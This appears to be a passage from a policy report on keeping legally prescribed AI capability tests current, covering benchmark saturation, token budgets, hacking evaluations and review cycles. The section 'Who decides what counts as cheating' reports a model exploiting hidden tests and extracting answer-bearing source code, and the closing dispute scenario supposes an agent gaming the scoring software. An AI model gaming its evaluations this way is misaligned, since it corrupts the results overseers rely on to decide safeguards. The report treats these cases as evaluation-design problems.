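A fixed test can also go out of date because models become able to answer nearly all its questions. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model scored 6.3% in July 2025. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6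 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026) reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores don't come from quite the same test. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five new versions between November 2025 and January 2026. Some were routine software updates, but the first raised the token budget tenfold because models kept running into the limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. By June the share had risen to 42%. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

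Models ranked much as before on the corrected set, but they all scored higher (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The repair and the larger budget therefore explain some of the rise from 6.3% to 97.6%, but most of it must come from better models, because repairing 19 problems could not account for a gain of 91 points. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the original problems, so a regulator can't assume that expert review will catch such errors in a legal test. OpenAI had a similar experience with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-repair tasks, which it audited in February 2026 and then stopped using to measure coding ability.

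A broken task usually makes a model look weaker than it is. If 15 of 40 hacking tasks had errors that rejected correct solutions, a model that solved 18 of the 25 sound tasks (72%) would score 45%, just under a 50% threshold for safeguards. A test that has become too easy instead errs towards caution, since every strong model crosses the threshold and gets safeguards.

Saturation is dangerous in rules that compare models, though. The EU Code lets a developer skip some duties if its new model scores no higher than a safe reference model. If the reference model scores 100%, no new model can score higher. The Code's other conditions would still apply, but the benchmark comparison would be worthless.

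*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a harder test from Epoch AI, made up of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem for each model, Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none. A legally prescribed test this hard could take longer to saturate, but a regulator would learn little from it while most models scored zero.

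### Higher scores for an unchanged model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose checklist for elicitation experiments regulators could partly copy, has also measured how raising the token budget affects an unchanged model's scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks in one simple harness. They recorded the point at which each attempt first succeeded, so they could work out from a single long run what the score would have been at every smaller budget. The models could submit many answers, and in half of the runs the testers told them whether an answer was right.

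| Benchmark | Usual published budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
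| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

A single token budget for every test would therefore be wasteful in some fields and far too low in others. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks were already large, which helps to explain their small gains. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models. Telling a model whether its answer is right may also overstate its ability in mathematics. In hacking, this feedback is fairly realistic, since an intruder knows whether the break-in worked.

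The hacking results are the most relevant for a dangerous-capability test. All ten models that AISI tried on its collection of hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a task, measured by the time a human expert would need, the best models can complete four times out of five. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. No model could finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network with less than 30 million tokens. In an earlier AISI study of two such simulated networks, going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the model.

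Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. When AISI used 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the growth trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper. A token minimum written into law would therefore miss more of what models can do with each generation, even if it was generous at first.

Larger budgets are not very expensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on the study, suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless attempts. This method suits a tester who has to save money, but it would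 make a poor legal minimum because a determined attacker may be willing to pay well above the lowest cost per success.

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as the budget rises. A law could require that check without setting a fixed budget. AISI admits that its finding may not apply to every field, and METR's results suggest that larger budgets don't keep improving results on all software tasks.

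### Who decides what counts as cheating

In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, and got three different estimates from the same data. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted secret source code that contained the expected answer.

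METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because hardly any data remain for the longest tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, which suggests that 270 hours is much too high.

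If a protocol fixes the harness and the token budget but has no rule for cheating, the two sides' results could still differ by a factor of 24, depending on how they count it. A developer that wants a low score will count cheating as failure. That rule is right for a test of honest software work, but much less clearly right for a cyber test, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some of the skill being tested. The best rule for a legal test is probably to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, and to report results with and without the cheating until that is done. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a regulator's re-test could find a different rate just because its wording differed.

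### Review cycles

Whoever writes a protocol into law has to decide how often to revise it. The chairs of the EU Code suggested a review about every two years. European standards commonly take around three years to write, and the first ones for AI ran late. Brundage wanted quarterly updates, with developers allowed to follow a version up to one quarter old. He thought slower updates would leave the Code far behind the state of the art, while faster ones, or no grace period, would make it hard to plan. Because rules tend to pile up, he also suggested aiming for under 50 pages or requiring some rules to be justified again each year.

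AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is included. For its own hacking tasks, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026, down from 8 months in November 2025 (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) over an interval of m months.

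| Age of the protocol | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times longer tasks | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 months (quarterly updates plus the grace period) | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 64 | 34 | 8 |
| 3 years | 512 | 202 | 23 |

The figures for long intervals depend heavily on the doubling time, and AISI nearly halved its estimate of that time in three months, so 512 is not a forecast. But even at the slowest rate, after two years a protocol written for models that can do one-hour tasks would be testing models that can do tasks lasting a full working day.

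This arithmetic describes progress between models, and doesn't help much in estimating what a test fails to draw out of any one of them. AISI measured its 4.7-month doubling time with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, so a frozen protocol can track progress quite well for a time, but it underestimates what the models can do. The difference between 2 hours and 14 is a factor of seven, or about eleven months of progress at the four-month rate. AISI keeps the budget low because success rates are otherwise too high for it to calculate the trend. A regulator could reasonably do the same for comparisons over time, as long as it used a different test to decide which models need safeguards.

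The arithmetic affects which tasks and budgets a protocol needs. The longest task in AISI's collection takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview already solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the human time a task takes, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. Tasks 64 times longer would then need 18 to 64 times as many tokens, raising a minimum of 10 million to between 180 and 640 million. The real increase may be smaller, because newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. A budget set in money, like the $300 per problem in the Erdős test, would buy more tokens over time without being revised, but only as fast as token prices fall.

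### The 40-task dispute with an ageing test

In the invented dispute, the developer and the regulator tested the same model six months apart. It solved 8 tasks in the first test and 24 in the second. The newer harness, the tenfold token budget or the scoring method could explain the increase, but progress in other models can't.

If the regulator's logs record when the agent solved each task, it can fill one gap without another run by counting the tasks solved in the first 10 million tokens. If the count is 9, the larger budget accounts for most of the gain in the new harness, and if it is 20, the harness itself does. This is only approximate, because an agent told it has 100 million tokens may start more slowly.

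The old harness still needs to be run with 100 million tokens. At AISI's prices, each attempt would cost less than about $120, so all 40 would cost less than $4,800, not the €20,000 assumed so far. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate in hacking tasks. On that pattern, if the old harness would solve 22 tasks with 100 million tokens, each doubling would add about four. A developer that tried 20 million and then 40 million tokens before release would have seen about 12 and then 16 tasks solved. If the old harness would solve only 9, the developer would have seen almost no improvement and could reasonably have stopped.

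Now suppose the agent obtained 6 of the regulator's 24 solutions by exploiting the scoring software. The score falls to 45% if those 6 count as failures, falls to 53% (18 of 34) if they are left out, and stays at 60% if they count as successes. The developer's threshold is 50%, so whether the re-test supports the regulator depends only on the scoring rule.

The protocol's age would matter as well. Suppose it prescribed the old harness and 10 million tokens, and took effect on the day of the release. With quarterly updates, the protocol could have added the newer harness before the re-test, and a developer with a continuing duty to evaluate would have had to use it once the grace period ended. With a review every two years, the developer could keep relying on its 20% score for another eighteen months after the regulator had measured 60%.
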